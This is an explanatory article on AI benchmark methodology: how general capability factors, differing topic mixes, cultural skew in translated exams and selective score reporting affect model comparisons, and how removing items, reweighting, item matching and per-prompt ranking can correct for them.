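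The assumption lets Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmarks in common. A model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. But if those scores come from topics where the model is unusually strong, its C will be too high, so the index can still depend on which topics each model was tested on. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which are more useful to someone who cares mainly about one of those fields.

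### What a single number misses

A single factor can dominate the scores without accounting for all the useful information in them. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one benchmark and predicting them from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%.

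The improvement is small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the additional information isn't specific to professional work. The advantage appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* illustrates what such additional structure might look like. In the data behind an earlier version of the ECI, the first component captured about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, gave high scores to models that were good at operating computers and completing multi-step tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. These models are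 now old, but the pattern suggests that a developer's priorities can give its models a distinctive profile.

### Topics outside the tests

Factor analysis can only describe the domains for which there are scores. If nobody tests models on cooking, we don't know how well a factor that accounts for 80% of the variance on other topics would predict cooking ability. The MMLU subjects and Zhu's benchmarks include no category for cooking or travel. The nearest evidence is from Arena, where the ranking on home maintenance closely matched the overall ranking, though smoothing may have made the match look closer than it is.

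How far a general factor extends to untested topics depends on why it exists. Epoch AI's post on Claude describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a better model should be better at planning dinners even if its developers never considered that task. In the contingent case, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Models could then improve less on a topic that developers ignored, without any effect on published scores.

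Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on could help tell the two cases apart. Haznitrama and colleagues provide a small example with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. Models' scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with about ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The researchers' overall score, which also includes text puzzles and two other kinds of task, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average. Puzzles about shapes also differ from ordinary benchmarks in format, so they are only indirect evidence about topics such as cooking.

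### Size and release date

Part of the general factor reflects differences in model size and release date. Larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a sample with many sizes and dates will have high correlations between domains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) concludes that the dominant factor in one large set of results appears to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks in that data from 0.64 to 0.48.

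Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' positions on the main factor. He then subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. The main factor now explained 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%.

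The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24 points. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models from 2023 onward and found that the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A strong general factor remains in both results, so the improvement in models over time can't be the only reason domains agree.

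The date effect reflects real improvement in newer models. Someone deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model can therefore expect the new one to win in nearly every domain. But the trend doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same month, so Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around the start of 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialize. He divided models into four periods and analyzed each one using the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

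| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models plausibly improved more at mathematics than at recalling facts, which would weaken the correlation between the two. But four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models and four tests, the first component would usually account for more than half of the variance even if the scores were random.

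Saturation may also explain the lower correlations. When recent models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even without specialization. Zhu's figure of 79.4% for July 2026 suggests that the factor remained strong on newer benchmarks, but this isn't conclusive because his sample covers a wider range of models than Krakauer's last period.

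Krakauer also looked for specialization by removing the first component and examining the remaining correlations. They averaged −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor, but the average would be about −1/4 even without trade-offs. This is because when five tests contribute about equally to the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. The differences between pairs are more informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, so models may well have strengths in these narrower areas.

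### High correlations and frequent reversals

A correlation close to 1 may seem incompatible with the reversals found on BenchHub and Arena. It isn't, because a correlation describes a whole group of models, and large differences between good and bad models dominate it. Take eight invented models and two domains:

| Model | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 88 |
| B | 88 | 92 |
| C | 72 | 68 |
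| D | 68 | 72 |
| E | 52 | 48 |
| F | 48 | 52 |
| G | 32 | 28 |
| H | 28 | 32 |

Model scores on cooking and law have a correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Yet every model changes places with its closest competitor between the two topics, so the best model for cooking isn't the best for law. Only these four of the 28 pairs reverse. No mix of the topics could put C ahead of A, but whichever topic has more weight determines whether A or B ranks higher.

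The same models can also look much less alike if we restrict the group. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of G points among the models, and that each model's special strengths add an independent variation of s points in each domain. The correlation between two domains is then

r = G² / (G² + s²)

If the scores follow bell curves, the share of pairs that change order from one domain to the other is arccos(r) / π, with the angle in radians. Keeping s at 4 points and reducing only the spread in general ability gives:

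| Spread in general ability (G) | Correlation between domains | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.93 | 12% |
| 5 points | 0.61 | 29% |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 44% |

The models' special strengths are equally large in all three rows. They hardly affect the ranking when the group includes both weak and strong models, but they determine much of it when the models are close, as in the BenchHub pairs with nearly equal overall scores.

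By the same formula, about 13% of model pairs would change order between two subjects even at MMLU's median correlation of 0.916. For 4,272 models, that is about 1.2 million of the 9.1 million possible pairs, though some of those reversals would be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues compared their ranking with one that assumed a single ability for all subjects. Under that assumption, about 30% of the questions had no influence on the estimates, compared with about 20% under their own method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.938, but 271 models were more than 1,000 places lower in the single-ability ranking. These models had done especially well on the questions that lost their influence, many of which were in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. Qwen2-72B ranked 17th under the researchers' method and 13th by average score, but 734th in the single-ability ranking.

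## Comparing scores that come from different mixes of topics

Rankings are this stable only when all the models take the same tests. Published scores often come from different tests, and then a model can be better at every topic and still have the lower score. Take two invented models:

| | Cooking | Medicine | Mix of its test | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 60 | 20% cooking, 80% medicine | 66 |
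| Model D | 85 | 55 | 80% cooking, 20% medicine | 79 |

C is 5 points better at both topics, but D's overall score is 13 points higher because most of D's questions are about cooking, the easier topic here. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. In a well-known comparison of two kidney stone treatments, open surgery had the higher success rate for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but the lower rate overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

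The gap between two overall scores has two parts, one for ability and one for the mix:

S_C − S_D = Σ w_C,d × (a_C,d − a_D,d) + Σ (w_C,d − w_D,d) × a_D,d

The first sum is C's lead when both models take C's test, which is 5 points. The second is D's score on C's test minus its score on its own test, which is −18 points. Together they make −13. Each percentage point of weight moved from medicine to cooking adds 0.3 points to either model's score, so D scores higher than C once its test has about 17 percentage points more cooking than C's.

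Giving both models the same mix prevents this reversal for averages, but not for every kind of score. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) uses AUROC to compare 35 methods of estimating how likely a model's answers are to be wrong. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. In 238 pairs of methods, the same method scored higher on all four benchmarks, but in 62 of those pairs the other method scored higher on some mixture of the four. This can happen because AUROC on a mixture also depends on comparisons between wrong answers from one benchmark and right answers from another, which the separate results don't measure.

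### Korean and English exams

Exams in different languages often cover different mixes of topics, even when their names suggest they match. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 76.1% of KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, while the English exam leans toward the humanities and social sciences. A model could therefore score lower on the Korean exam because of the subjects tested rather than because its Korean is weaker.

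*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its 35,030 questions from Korean licensing exams, which is why it covers subjects such as gas technology and aviation engineering. Its test set is filled with the questions that people most often got wrong, so it differs from MMLU in difficulty as well as in subjects.

Comparing different models' Korean scores is much safer, because the models all answer the same questions. GPT-4 had the highest overall score in 2024, at 60%. But it scored only 35% on Korean history, compared with 44% for HyperCLOVA X, a model made for Korean.

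Some test makers warn against comparing scores across languages. *TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a set of questions in many languages, says its scores are not comparable across languages because each language has its own questions, annotators and Wikipedia articles. *M-GATE* (2026) includes a grammar test with 100 items per language, chosen to be the hardest available in each. It says readers can use the scores to find the best model for Nepali, but not to conclude that a model understands one language three times better than another.

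Translating one test into every language gives every version the same mix of topics. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) takes a similar approach to measuring how well models predict text, and recommends comparing languages only on passages with the same meaning. But a faithful translation also keeps the original's assumptions about where its readers live.

### American questions in every language

A test can have the right share of history questions even if most of them are about one country. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of regional skew in 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three people read each question and marked whether answering it took knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They found that 28% did. The paper calls these "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic".

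North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and South Asian culture, the next largest group, for 4%. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Translated versions of the exam still contain questions about American law and government.

The share of such questions is 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science and mathematics. Every question in the moral scenarios subject counts, because the instructions specify American moral standards. The 28% figure is an average that weights every subject equally, but moral scenarios is one of the largest subjects, so the share of all MMLU questions is probably higher.

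Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models in 42 languages and compared the ranking on each kind of question with the ranking on the whole sample. On average, 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the culturally agnostic ones. Most of the moves on the culturally sensitive questions must have been by a single place, because the 5.7 models moved only 7.3 places in total.

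The difference between 5.7 and 3.4 is weaker evidence than it seems. The culturally agnostic questions are 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will naturally resemble the ranking on the whole. The culturally sensitive set has only 792 questions, which makes its ranking noisier. The two sets also have very different mixes of subjects:

| Subject group | Culturally sensitive questions | Culturally agnostic questions |
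|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Science and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business and other | 12.6% | 9.8% |

A model may move up on the culturally sensitive questions because it is better at philosophy than at physics, whatever it knows about America.

The same problem affects the average scores. Large open-weight models got 66.8% on the culturally sensitive questions and 61.6% on the others. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to the subjects, since these models generally did better in the humanities and social sciences. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that cultural knowledge is easy for them. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones. The more likely cause of this reversal is a different selection of subjects or questions.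 The equal numbers can't have caused it, because each average uses only one kind of question.

More recent work finds less effect on rankings. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages and found that the models ranked very similarly on culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions from translated MMLU. The models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes rankings agree more.

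Translated MMLU agreed less well with some tests written in the local language. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 where the local test shared school curriculum content with MMLU, so about one pair in 18 changed order. For questions about Swedish people and events it was 0.51, or about one pair in four. These were also the only questions without answer options, so the format may explain some of the disagreement. Translated MMLU is probably adequate for choosing a model to teach physics in Swedish, but someone building a guide to Swedish public life should test models on questions about Sweden.

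### General tests and their successors

English tests meant to measure general ability can differ in their mix of topics as much as tests in two languages. Most questions in MixEval are on the humanities and social sciences, as in MMLU, compared with 25.5% in Chatbot Arena. MixEval consists of existing test questions selected for their resemblance to people's web queries. It and Arena are both meant to represent real users, but their mixes differ, perhaps because people ask a chatbot for different things than they ask a search engine. This difference doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models much. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.96 between MixEval and Arena.

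Even for a single test, the published topic mix depends on whether one counts subjects or questions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists MMLU as 23% humanities and 21% social sciences. Those figures match each group's share of the subjects. Counted by questions, four humanities subjects alone (professional law, moral scenarios, moral disputes and philosophy) make up 22% of the exam.

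New versions of a test bring new mixes too. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a successor to MMLU whose makers removed trivial and faulty questions and added problems from three sources of science and mathematics questions. *MMLU-CF* (2024) presents another successor, whose main purpose is to avoid questions that models have already seen. Their mixes have little in common:

| Subject | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-CF |
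|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 3% | 13.1% |
| Health | 7% | 12.2% |
| History | 3% | 11.5% |

The MMLU-CF paper acknowledges that its mix of topics may slightly affect how models perform. MMLU-Pro also has up to ten answer options instead of four, so random guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. If a model gets 90% on MMLU and 75% on MMLU-Pro, the drop could come from the subjects, the extra options or the harder questions, and readers can't tell how much each contributed from the two totals alone.

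### When developers choose which scores to report

A company announcing a new model usually shows a table of benchmark results and chooses which benchmarks to include. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were named by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. Even the most common one, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, was missing from more than half of the announcements. The study left out technical documents, where developers may report more results.

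Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can make a model look better even if every reported score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models each average 70% on ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 8 points across benchmarks. If one developer reports all ten scores and the other reports only its best five, the second model will appear to average about 76%.

A missing score is not in itself evidence that a model did badly on a benchmark. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no published scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian models do best. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* points out that developers may skip a test because it has become too easy, to save money, or for strategic reasons.

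Developers seem fairly honest about the scores they publish. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, on one model from each of several developers, its results were close to the developers' own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 84.8% against a reported 86.4%, and Mistral Large scored higher in Epoch AI's run than in its developer's. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that readers should worry more about which scores are missing than about false ones.

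The benchmarks that developers have in common cover a narrow range of topics. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examines the main results tables for four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. All four tables include GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but none includes any of seven tests of how well models handle very long texts. GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, so comparing scores on it is weak evidence of how the models compare in law or cooking.

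Missing scores are less harmful if the remaining ones predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They kept the 84 models and 133 benchmarks with the most data, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error was 3.9 points. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to separate two close competitors. The researchers could check their predictions only against published scores, so if developers tend to withhold bad results, the predictions for the missing scores will be too high.

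A single-ability index, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, can also compare models with different sets of results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method of this kind and notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would effectively double its weight. Topics with many separate benchmarks can therefore count for more.

### Checking whether two scores are comparable

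A reader with two published scores can work through these steps:

1. Find the exact version, language and subset of each test. If both models answered the same questions and both scores use the same kind of average, the mix of topics can't explain the gap.
2. Compare the test conditions, including the instructions, the tools and how long each model could reason. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found scores of 58.3% and 45.3% for the same model on the same benchmark in two different sources. On a test in which another AI plays the customer, changing that AI moved a score by up to 23.7 points.
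3. If the questions differ, look for scores by topic and recompute both totals with one set of weights. With equal weights for cooking and medicine, C gets 75 and D gets 70. This works only if the two tests' questions on each topic are about equally hard.
4. Look for a third model that took both tests. Suppose it scored 62 on C's test and 80 on D's. C is then 4 points above it and D is 1 point below, which suggests that C is better, even without any scores by topic. Several such models would be better than one, since a single model may have unusual strengths.
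5. If only the totals and the mixes are available, estimate how much the mix could matter. Other models' results may show that cooking scores are usually about 30 points higher than medicine scores. D's test has 60 percentage points more cooking, so the mix could be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. That is more than D's 13-point lead, so the totals don't show which model is better. A 25-point lead would be too large for the mix alone to explain.
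6. Allow for chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the variation between repeated runs of the same test at 1 to 3 points, in addition to the error from having a limited number of questions.

If the gap is still ambiguous after these steps, the reliable solution is to run both models on the same questions.

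## Methods for correcting the mix

Even when two models are compared fairly on the same questions, those questions may include too much law or too little cooking for the purpose. A test maker can correct this by removing questions, changing their weights, or choosing questions that resemble what people ask. Statistical models can make scores for small domains less noisy, and some tools let users set the weights. Any correction needs a target mix, such as one based on usage, employment, or equal shares for each topic.

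### Removing items

Removal requires a topic label for each item and a target share for each topic. The largest test that matches the target exactly has this many items:

N = the smallest value of n_d / t_d

When a test is cut down to match a target mix, each domain d limits the new test to n_d / t_d items, where n_d is the number of items available in the domain and t_d is its target share. Suppose a test has 900 professional items and 100 everyday items, and its makers want equal numbers of each. The everyday items limit the new test to 100 / 0.5 = 200 items, so the makers must drop 800 of the original 1,000.

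Most test makers settle for a rougher balance. The best-documented case is SimpleQA, a test of factual recall that OpenAI released in late 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, such as when an Algerian artist was born. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the questions, or 2.7%, were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspect that some question writers produced near-copies because of how the project rewarded them. In their view, SimpleQA also had too many questions on science and technology. The answer to 32.8% of its questions was a date.

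They cut the test to 1,000 questions in several steps and tracked the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leading model on this test:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
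| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the 1,000 hardest | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly every question, so its score is close to its accuracy on all questions.

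The score fell from 55.0 to 54.0 at the balancing step, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of topic. Haas and colleagues balanced the types of answer first and the topics second. Within each group they also kept the hardest questions, preferring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This would lower most models' scores even if the topics stayed the same. Chance may also have contributed, since removing 637 of 1,855 questions at random would typically move the score by about 0.8 points. To isolate the effect of topic, they could have chosen questions at random within each topic, or kept all 1,855 and changed only their weights.

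Correcting the answers changed the score more than balancing the topics did. Accepting a range of values for numeric answers raised the score by 1.9 points without removing any questions.

The ranking of the 13 models hardly changed between the original test and the final one. DeepSeek R1 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini moved ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models and GPT-4o lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points each, while most of the others changed by less than 2. The selection method may explain these larger drops, because mistakes by GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model helped determine which questions stayed. A test maker who wants hard questions should therefore avoid selecting them with the models under comparison or closely related ones.

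### Changing the weights

Reweighting keeps every item and multiplies its result by a weight:

w = target share of the item's domain / actual share of the item's domain

In the example with 900 professional and 100 everyday items, a target of half each gives every professional item a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and every everyday item a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted average then has the right mix, but half of it depends on only 100 items. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

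effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

*Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each item right, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

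A sample of 360 is still much better than the 200 items left after removal. If results vary about equally in every domain, reweighting is at least as precise as removing items to match the same target. But removal leaves a smaller test that is cheaper to run and that anyone can score with a plain average.

The formula also helps a test maker decide which items to write next. Another 100 everyday items would raise the effective sample size from 360 to about 655, while another 100 professional items would raise it only to 364.

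*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that shows what causes the loss. If the weights average 1, then

effective sample size / n = 1 / (1 + variance of the weights)

The test loses more precision as the weights become more uneven. The paper also recommends reporting the largest weight as a share of the total, to show whether one item dominates. In the example, each everyday item counts for 0.5% of the score, nine times as much as a professional item.

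Reweighting often reduces the effective sample size only modestly, as it does when all of MMLU's subjects count equally. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights test items for a different purpose, to compare how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. Across 120 comparisons, the median effective sample size was 90% of the actual number of items. It was below half in five comparisons and 14% in the worst, so it's worth calculating each time.

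Reweighting cannot correct for a domain that has no items, because the formula would divide by zero. The test maker can still calculate how much the missing domain could matter. Suppose travel has a target share of 10%, the test has no travel items, and a model scores 80% on everything else. Its score on the full target must be between 72%, if it would get every travel question wrong, and 82%, if it would get every one right. One model is certain to be ahead of another on the full target only if it leads by more than about 11 points on the topics the test covers. A smaller lead is still some evidence, because one model is unlikely to get every travel question right while the other gets every one wrong.

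Reweighting also can't fix a bad selection of items within a domain. For example, giving MMLU's nutrition questions more weight still wouldn't test whether a model can suggest what to make for dinner.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) examines selection bias using a set of rated model responses in 63 domains. The researchers drew samples in which responses people had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The error was about as large as in a typical opt-in online survey. The ratings in such a sample don't reveal the bias, and weighting by topic wouldn't remove it if it occurs within every topic.

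The paper therefore recommends probability sampling, in which every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The evaluator can then weight each result by one divided by that chance. This is easier for benchmarks than for opinion polls, where some of the people selected don't respond. But as with any random sampling, the sample is only guaranteed to represent the pool it came from.

### Choosing items that resemble real questions

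A test maker can use real questions to choose the items instead of setting a target share for each topic. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) matched questions people wrote on the web with existing test items that had answer keys.

To build MixEval, researchers first trained an open-weight model to recognize questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and it found about two million. GPT-4 Turbo then removed text that wasn't a question and requests involving images or other media. The researchers sampled from the remaining questions and searched 18 benchmarks for the item most similar to each one, using embeddings to compare meanings. The resulting test has 4,000 items, of which 31% come from the trivia set TriviaQA and 21% from MMLU.

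This method needs no list of topics, and the makers can refresh the test by drawing new web questions. Five models' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.36 points across five versions built from different draws. Running the test took about 6% of the time and cost of running MMLU.

However, the most similar item may not be very similar. A request for ways to use up half a cabbage might be matched to a trivia question about vegetables, because the pool contains no recipe requests. Matching can reproduce the topics people write about without testing the help they want. BenchHub's classifier puts less than 0.3% of MixEval's items in its category for values and alignment, and most of them under knowledge. Large benchmarks also tend to supply more items because they offer more possible matches.

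Ni and colleagues evaluated MixEval by comparing its ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult items. Two simpler mixtures had clearly lower correlations. One took an equal number of items from each benchmark, and the other used MixEval's number from each benchmark but chose the items at random. The choice of individual items therefore mattered more than the number from each benchmark.

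It is much less clear that the better mix of topics caused the improvement. GSM8K, a narrow test of school arithmetic, correlated with Arena at 0.78, while BoolQ, whose questions come from Google searches and closely match web questions in topic, correlated at only 0.37. Matching also raised the correlation for individual benchmarks, even though each matched subset was no broader than its source benchmark. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty may explain part of these gains.

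Arena is also an odd standard for a test based on web questions, because Ni and colleagues found that Arena prompts are more technical than what people write on the web. If the mix of topics strongly affected the ranking, matching MixEval's mix to the web should have lowered its agreement with Arena. The models compared also differed widely in ability, from the small MPT-7B-Chat to GPT-4o. The high correlation is therefore better evidence that the ranking of such unequal models stays similar when the mix changes than that MixEval has the right mix.

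The method for choosing the hard items is useful for any target mix. Items that more models failed were more likely to be selected, but a check rejected any item that would have moved the mix too far from that of the full test. SimpleQA Verified's final step selected the hardest questions without such a check, which could have undone some of the balancing.

### Estimating domain scores together

Even when a test is weighted correctly, the scores in its small domains may be very noisy. A model's results in other domains can help, because models that are good at chemistry are usually good at physics too. Xie and colleagues use an item response model, a method psychologists developed for human exams, to combine a model's results in a small domain with its results in other domains.

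The input is a table showing which model answered which item correctly. The probability that model i gets item j in domain t right is

1 / (1 + e^−(a_j × θ_i,t + d_j))

θ_i,t is the model's ability in the domain, d_j is how easy the item is, and a_j is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The formula works like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that each model has a separate ability for every domain. Abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each domain. If a = 0, every model has the same chance, so the item provides no information about ability.

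One could fit this model separately in each domain, but small domains would get imprecise estimates. One could also assume a single ability for all domains, which would hide real differences between them. Xie and colleagues' method is a compromise between the two. It chooses the abilities and item properties that minimize

Σ (misfit in domain t / number of items in domain t) + λ × Σ √(1 − r_t²)

The first sum measures how badly the estimates fit the answers. Dividing by the number of items prevents large subjects such as professional law from dominating the general ability. In the second sum, r_t is the correlation between the models' abilities in domain t and their general ability. The penalty is zero for a domain that orders and spaces the models exactly as general ability does, 0.44 when the correlation is 0.9, and 1 when it is zero.

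The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, abilities are estimated separately for each domain, and as λ grows very large, each model's estimated ability becomes the same in every domain. Xie and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, hiding some of the answers and checking which value predicted them best. With the penalty, a model that does badly on a few physics questions but well everywhere else gets a higher physics estimate than those few answers alone would suggest.

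The method was tested on simulated results for 100 models in 18 domains of 50 to 100 items each. Its domain estimates were clearly more accurate than estimates made separately for each domain, at every level of difference between domains tested. Compared with estimates based on a single shared ability, they were about as accurate when the domains were very similar and much more accurate when the domains differed more. The three methods gave similar estimates of general ability. The simulated answers followed the same formula that the method assumes, so the method may help less on real tests.

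Ranking 4,272 models by general ability on MMLU gave much the same order as ranking them by a plain average of their subject scores. The rank correlation was 0.958, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 models. The method is therefore more useful for scores in small subjects than for deciding which models are best overall.

It also identifies suspicious questions. About a fifth of the items had an estimated a of zero, and models answered only 17% of these correctly on average, compared with 64.5% of the rest. Random guessing would do better, so something was steering models away from the keyed answer. Many of these items were in the error-prone virology subject. Wrong answer keys could explain this, but so could tricky questions that only better models would get right. Giving these items no influence makes sense if their keys are wrong, but otherwise it discards useful questions.

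The method can't distinguish ability from memorized answers. A model trained on all the test questions does well in every subject, just as a model with high general ability would. Seventeen of the method's top 20 models belong to a single series of fine-tuned models, and leaderboard users had already questioned that series' results.

Borrowing from other domains also can't measure ability in a domain the test leaves out. If the test had no cooking items, only the penalty would affect the cooking estimates, so the method would assume that cooking ability equals general ability. Because the method puts abilities on the same scale in every domain, a user with a target mix should convert them back into expected accuracies before applying the target shares.

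### Letting users pick the topics

Arena's votes cover hundreds of topics, so a user could get a more relevant ranking by keeping only the topics that matter to them. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this with the 2025 votes. It shows the topics as a tree, and the user can select branches, leave out subtopics and give some topics more weight. The tool ranks the models by their win rates on that selection and updates the ranking after every change. The user can also open example prompts to check what a topic contains.

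Ten people who had built or evaluated AI systems, or had comparable academic experience, tried it in 45-minute interviews. They included engineers, a credit data analyst and a university lecturer. Each chose the best of ten models for a scenario, such as a tutoring chatbot, while thinking aloud.

The participants often found that a broad topic included material they didn't need. One, who was choosing a model for teaching mathematics, kept only the high school and early undergraduate subtopics. Another had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics.

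Several participants noticed that narrow selections of topics left very few votes. Kimi had won 100% of its votes in one mathematics education topic, but one participant ignored this result because the sample was small. Another added related topics to get more votes, which made the ranking more reliable but less specific. Two participants doubled the weight of the topics they cared about most. The mathematics teacher's evaluator instead discounted a topic about comparing decimals, reasoning that students could manage that on their own.

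The participants used the tool carefully, but they were experts, and researchers were watching them. The study had no comparison group and didn't check whether anyone ended up with a better model. The rankings still depend on Arena's voters, whose choices are unreliable on some practical and mathematical questions.

### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Small samples limit any ranking based on a narrow topic. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would require Arena to collect around a million votes in total.

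They avoided this by training a language model to predict the ranking. They replaced the part of the model that produces text with one that gives a rating for each of 130 models. For each of up to 1.5 million past votes, training adjusted the ratings to make the actual winner more likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. The finished system predicts how all the models would rank on a new prompt without running any of them.

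A company can apply this to its own past prompts. For each prompt, the system predicts how often each model would beat every other model. It averages these win rates over all the prompts, then finds the set of ratings that best fits the averages. Averaging the ratings instead would give a different result. Suppose model A is rated 2 units above model B on coding prompts and 1 unit below it on writing prompts, and the company has equal numbers of each. A would win 88% of the coding votes and 27% of the writing votes, or 57% overall. The average rating gap of half a unit would imply 62%.

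Because the company supplies the prompts, the mix of topics matches its own use, and it doesn't need topic labels or new votes. In tests on Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, the combined ranking came close to the one based on actual votes after only 100 to 250 prompts. However, both categories are common on Arena, so the system had plenty of votes to learn from. For something as rare as joining SQL tables, the system has to generalize from related prompts, and there may be too few votes to check the result.

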